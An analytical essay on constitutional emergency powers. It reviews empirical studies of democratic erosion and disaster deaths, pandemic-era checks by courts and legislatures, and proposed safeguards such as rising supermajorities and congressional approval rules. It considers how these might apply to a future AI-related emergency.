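*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. It measured erosion using ratings that the V-Dem institute collects from more than 3,000 country experts. Lührmann and Rooney described an earlier version of the study in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. The analysis allowed for other possible causes, such as economic development and inequality. When a significant decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy collapsed in 86 per cent of cases.

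The 75 per cent increase is relative. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, its chance in a year of emergency would be 3.5 per cent, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. The estimate also depends on choices about data and method. The first edition, Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries and the same years but reported 59 per cent.

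Cause and effect are harder to establish. A leader who already wants to dismantle a democracy has good reason to declare an emergency, and might have found another way without one. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this in 2019, comparing an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. The experts may also have lowered a country's rating partly because its leader was ruling by decree, in which case the study would, to some extent, be measuring the same event twice.

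In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018. He found a link between democratic decline and emergencies declared over domestic events that people had caused, but no link for emergencies over natural disasters. This suggests that the leader's motive matters at least as much as the powers, since a government can often use similar powers after a flood and after a riot. Abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and where opposition parties could investigate the government. It also depended on how the emergency provisions were designed.

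In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali collected 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocratic governments. Among 97 emergencies over domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds. Countries with two chambers of parliament had more unlawful emergencies than countries with one.

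An AI emergency would have human causes, so these results put it in the more dangerous group. However, none of the studies covers an AI emergency, and a laboratory accident may tempt a president less than a riot does.

### Whether stronger powers save lives

People accept emergency powers because they expect better protection in return. In a separate study, Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this expectation using natural disasters, which governments cannot cause as a pretext for declaring an emergency. They used data from 1990 to 2011 for up to 122 countries. Each of their 1,511 observations covers one country in one year when a disaster affected at least one in a thousand inhabitants.

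The study scores each constitution from 0 to 1 on six features. Three determine how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must consent and on what grounds. The other three cover the powers the government then gains: to dissolve parliament, to suspend rights, and to take property or censor the press. The study's model predicts the logarithm of the number of deaths from the logarithm of the number of people affected, the constitutional scores, and other factors such as income, population and type of government.

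Disasters of a given size killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this result. The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference overall, although earthquakes and floods seem to have killed more people where an emergency was easy to declare. In serious disasters, governments with more emergency power also committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment.

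The evidence is too weak to conclude that the powers caused deaths. If they did, the effect should appear mainly when a government can use them, but the result was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Constitutions also rarely change, so the study mostly compares different countries, which differ in ways that no dataset captures. Bjørnskov and Voigt ruled out one alternative explanation, that disaster-prone countries write more permissive constitutions.

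The safer conclusion is that 22 years of disasters provide no evidence that broader emergency powers save lives. This applies only partly to AI, because rescuers can dig people out of rubble without suspending anyone's rights, but a government may need legal authority to make an unwilling company stop.

### Courts and legislatures in the pandemic

In *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule argued that legal checks do little to restrain a president. Posner (2020), in *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*, called the coronavirus an opportunity to evaluate theories of crisis government. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) evaluated them in *The Bound Executive*, using a survey of over a hundred countries. They recorded the legal basis of each government's response, whether courts and legislatures oversaw it, and whether regional or local governments resisted. They concluded that courts, legislatures,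 and regional or local governments had all played important roles in constraining national executives.

Arnhart's *Emergency Powers During the Pandemic* (2020) reports that, in a survey of 106 countries, only 43 per cent of those with a constitutional emergency regime had used it. In at least ten countries, all authoritarian, the executive acted without any clear legal basis. Ginsburg and Versteeg's *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive* reports that courts elsewhere enforced the procedures for declaring an emergency, weighed restrictions against rights, sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus, and supervised decisions to postpone elections.

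A survey like this can show that courts and legislatures kept working. It is less able to show how much difference they made, because a government that expects to lose in court may hold back without any ruling, and one that does lose may reissue the same order with better paperwork. The survey's timing also makes governments look better. Ginsburg and Versteeg dated their article July 2020, a month after Hungary lifted its first state of danger and four months before it declared the second. *Expectations and Vietnam's responses during COVID-19* raises another objection, that the survey treats defiance by local governments as a check on power. A mayor who defies the capital by imposing a harsher lockdown is also using executive power.

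*This time is different* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that many governments used the first wave of Covid-19 as a pretext to restrict the media, and that many issued executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies, the reverse of the usual pattern. It also found that countries with a better rule of law had a higher risk of unlawful behaviour.

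The two teams may partly be describing the same events. When a court strikes down a lockdown, one researcher can record it as evidence that judicial checks work, and another as an unlawful use of emergency powers. Most courts independent enough to rule against the government are in democracies, which could make democracies look more lawless than they are. The remaining disagreement is about how much a ruling is worth after people have already spent weeks under an unlawful order.

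Ginsburg and Versteeg expect an executive to face fewer constraints in a national security crisis than in a pandemic. A pandemic moves slowly, information about it is scattered, and a national government needs local ones to carry out its policies. AI incidents have features of both. In July two private companies held most of the information about the break-in, but the June order against Anthropic rested on a secret security judgement.

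### A rising majority for each renewal

In most parliamentary systems, the majority that keeps the government in office can also renew its emergency powers. In his 2004 article *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring progressively larger majorities for renewal. The executive could act alone for a week or two while the legislature considered the matter. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months, 60 per cent of the members could extend it for another two, and 70 per cent for two more. After that, every extension would need 80 per cent.

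Ackerman reasoned that a government can persuade much of the opposition if the danger is real and lasting, but not if it is a pretext. He also wanted opposition members to hold a majority of seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, so that the people whose votes the government needs can see its evidence.

Hungary's parliament has 199 members, and Orbán's governing parties won 135 seats in 2022. If each percentage applies to all members, his majority would have failed at the third vote:

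| Vote | Share required | Votes needed | Orbán's 135 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than half | 100 | Enough |
| Second | 60 per cent | 120 | Enough |
| Third | 70 per cent | 140 | 5 short |
| Fourth and later | 80 per cent | 160 | 25 short |

The war emergency began in late May 2022, so the third vote would have come in about October 2022, more than three and a half years before the emergency ended. Orbán might have found five votes in a small far-right party with six seats, but he would hardly have found 25. Counting only the members who vote would not have helped him for long either. The last extension, in October 2025, passed with 69.4 per cent of the votes cast, 127 to 56.

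The rule would have worked less well in the pandemic. It would not have affected the first state of danger, which ended before a third vote was due. In the second, the third vote would have come around March 2021, when the government had just closed schools and most shops again because of a severe new wave of infections. Orbán then had 133 seats, seven fewer than he needed. The opposition might have supplied the votes in return for narrower powers, the kind of bargain Ackerman had in mind. It might also have refused out of distrust, and the legal basis for the closures would then have lapsed during the worst weeks of the pandemic.

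A larger problem is that Orbán could have abolished the rule. Amending the Hungarian constitution takes two-thirds of all members, or 133 votes, and he had that many in both parliaments. Drafters could require 80 per cent to change the rule itself, but a similar safeguard failed in Hungary. From 1995 the constitution required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for writing a new one. Orbán's party repealed that requirement in 2010 with its two-thirds majority, which it could do because the requirement was itself open to ordinary amendment. Péter Magyar's party now has 141 seats, one more than the third vote would need.

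A government can also avoid the rule by using a different law. South Africa's constitution has a mild version of the rule, requiring a simple majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60 per cent for later ones. When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in parliament. It lasted from March 2020 to April 2022.

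High thresholds also do little when the opposition is frightened. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6. Eight months later, after the attack in Nice, it extended it again by 489 to 26. Both votes would have met Ackerman's highest threshold, even as a share of all 577 members. The emergency ended in November 2017, when a new law made several of its powers permanent.

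### Making Congress approve an emergency

The main American proposals use a single vote rather than a rising scale. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Ilya Somin (2026), a law professor who helped bring one of the cases against Trump's tariffs, complains that presidents have tried to turn emergency powers into "blank checks". He and another law professor, Joshua Braver, want emergencies to expire after a short time unless Congress approves them, and want courts to review them more closely. Somin's article appeared on 20 November, soon after the Democrats won both chambers, and he urges Congress to use the opportunity.

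An approval rule would restore most of the power Congress lost in *Chadha* without the Supreme Court having to overrule that decision. An emergency would end unless both houses voted to continue it, so a simple majority in either house could end it, and Congress would not have to override a veto. Congress would have more power than it did in 1976, when both houses had to vote to end an emergency.

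The border wall emergency of 2019 would have lapsed within weeks under a rule requiring congressional approval, since both houses voted against it. The energy emergency of 2025 would probably have survived, because the Senate voted not to end it. An approval rule restrains a president whose own party has doubts or who faces an opposition majority. When the president has a loyal majority in both houses, the rule adds little beyond a debate and a recorded vote.

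The best-known bill of this kind is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would require Congress's approval for a national emergency to continue past 30 days. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that it passed committees in both the House and the Senate in December 2024 with only one vote against. Groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Taxpayers Union had called for reform that October. Biden was still president and Trump was about to succeed him, so both parties had reason to worry about how a president might use emergency powers.

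Agreement in committee did not lead to a law. By May 2026 nobody had reintroduced the ARTICLE ONE Act or the similar REPUBLIC Act in the Congress that began in January 2025. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so any reform will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. Trump could veto it, and the Democrats will not have the two-thirds of the Senate needed to override him. Congress might have a better chance with a rule that takes effect in January 2029, because neither party knows who will be president then.

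For AI, much depends on whether the bill covers IEEPA, which a 2019 Senate bill exempted. Most current emergencies rest on that law, so covering it would require dozens of votes a year on uncontroversial sanctions. Congress would probably approve them in one bundle, which could include an emergency that deserved real debate.

Closer judicial review also depends on how a law is written, as the Michigan coal plant case showed. Unless the bill defines a "national emergency", judges would have to supply their own definition, and many would rather defer to the president. Americans for Prosperity Foundation also points out that a president risks little by declaring an emergency, since the declaration takes effect immediately and courts move slowly.

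Deadlock is the most serious objection to a short time limit. The House of Representatives held no votes from 19 September to 12 November 2025 because of a budget dispute. If a president had declared an emergency on 1 October, a 30-day limit would have ended it whether or not the danger was real. A bill could require a vote by a fixed day, but the House could suspend that deadline, as it did with the tariff emergencies. Under an approval rule, however, delay would end an emergency instead of letting it continue, as it does now, so leaders who wanted to keep the emergency would have a strong reason to call their members back.

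Pennsylvania has tried almost exactly this reform. In June 2020 its Republican legislature voted to end the COVID-19 emergency declared by Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, but the state supreme court ruled that the resolution needed his signature, much as *Chadha* would have required. Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022) reports more than 300 state measures in 2021 to limit governors' powers, including two constitutional amendments that Pennsylvania's voters approved that May. Emergencies declared by the state's governor now end after 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and the legislature can end them without the governor's consent.

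Pennsylvania lawmakers ended the COVID-19 emergency within a month of the vote. In August they also let an opioid overdose emergency lapse, although Governor Tom Wolf had kept it in force since January 2018 and wanted to continue it. An addiction crisis that lasts for years is a matter for ordinary law, but the officials working on it lost powers they had been using. When a bridge on I-95 collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, the new time limit caused no difficulty because traffic was moving again after 12 days.

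Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls the state reforms a shortsighted and constitutionally suspect overcorrection. He argues that governors had acquired these powers over generations of practical experience, and that legislatures removed them in reaction to one unusual crisis. His objection to the timing is reasonable, since a legislature angry about lockdowns is not well placed to design rules for an earthquake or a cyberattack. The I-95 case suggests that a 21-day limit is workable for a sudden accident, but the limit would be much harder to work under in a slow emergency with a hostile legislature.

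Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, surveyed the emergency laws of all fifty states and found that most legislatures could end a whole emergency but could not change a single rule within it. A legislator who supported hospital measures but opposed a curfew had to accept both or neither. Weiss proposes a fast procedure for approving a governor's rules. A similar procedure for AI would let Congress keep an order suspending one dangerous model while rejecting a ban on publishing research.

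### When each safeguard has held

Time limits have mostly worked when the government no longer wanted the power. The British Parliament limited most of the emergency powers in its Coronavirus Act of 2020 to two years, with a vote every six months. The House of Commons renewed them by 330 votes to 24 and then by 484 to 76, and they expired on schedule in March 2022, when the government had already decided to live with the virus. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a time limit ended an emergency that the governor wanted to keep, because extending it required the consent of a legislature that his opponents controlled. Most governments give these powers back, and a time limit matters for the few that do not. By early 2025, according to Horváth, Hungary was the only European country apart from Ukraine that had kept some kind of emergency in force continuously, or nearly so, since the start of the pandemic.

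A legislative vote can end an emergency within hours if the opposition has a majority and the executive has no veto. President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. About two and a half hours later, the 190 of its 300 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution requires the president to comply with such a vote, and Yoon did so before dawn. Eighteen of the 190 were from his own party, but the opposition had enough votes without them.

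The vote also depended on members getting into the building. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary*, from a five-country comparison, credits large public mobilisation, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation by the security forces. Under American rules, the same 63 per cent of members would not have been enough to override a veto.

A government can also get around a vote against extending an emergency by declaring a new one. In February 2021 the Czech lower house refused to extend a minority government's state of emergency. Three days later the government declared a new one at the request of the regional governors. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* describes "executive arrogance" in the country that led to an unconstitutional declaration. A limit on renewals therefore needs to be backed by a limit on declaring another emergency over the same danger.

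Courts have been most effective when judges were independent, the law gave them a clear test, and somebody with political weight brought the case. In March 2020 Kosovo's government restricted people's movement by its own decision. The president, a rival of the prime minister, went to the Constitutional Court, which ruled eight days after the decision that such restrictions needed a law from parliament. Hungary's Constitutional Court also ruled against its government in 2026, but only after the government had lost an election. Challengers in the tariff and coal plant cases had less success, because they won only after the orders had been in force for months or had expired.

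A limit on an emergency power works only when the executive has no broader power available for the same purpose. A 1976 Michigan law required the legislature's approval for any emergency longer than 28 days. In April 2020 the legislature refused to extend the COVID-19 emergency, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued it under a 1945 law that had no time limit. The state supreme court struck down the 1945 law in October. Within days, the state health department reissued many of the restrictions under a public health law.

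Whitmer's use of the health law was not simply evasion, because the epidemic was real and the law was valid. But it shows that a carefully written AI statute would achieve little if a president could use IEEPA, the Defense Production Act or an export-control letter instead whenever the statute's conditions were inconvenient. Congress could make the new statute the only lawful way to halt a training run, but a court could enforce that only if someone discovered the breach.

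Whether a government publishes its use of emergency powers affects how soon anyone can use the other safeguards. In March 2020 the Israeli government openly authorised its domestic security service to track the phones of people infected with the coronavirus. Opponents went to the Supreme Court within days, and in late April the judges ruled that the tracking could continue only with legislation. The Israeli parliament passed a law in July, so the tracking resumed under rules it had debated. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international calls without a warrant, although a 1978 law set out an exclusive procedure for such surveillance. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, and a court first ruled against it eight months later. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2007 because the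 challengers could not prove that the agency had listened to them.
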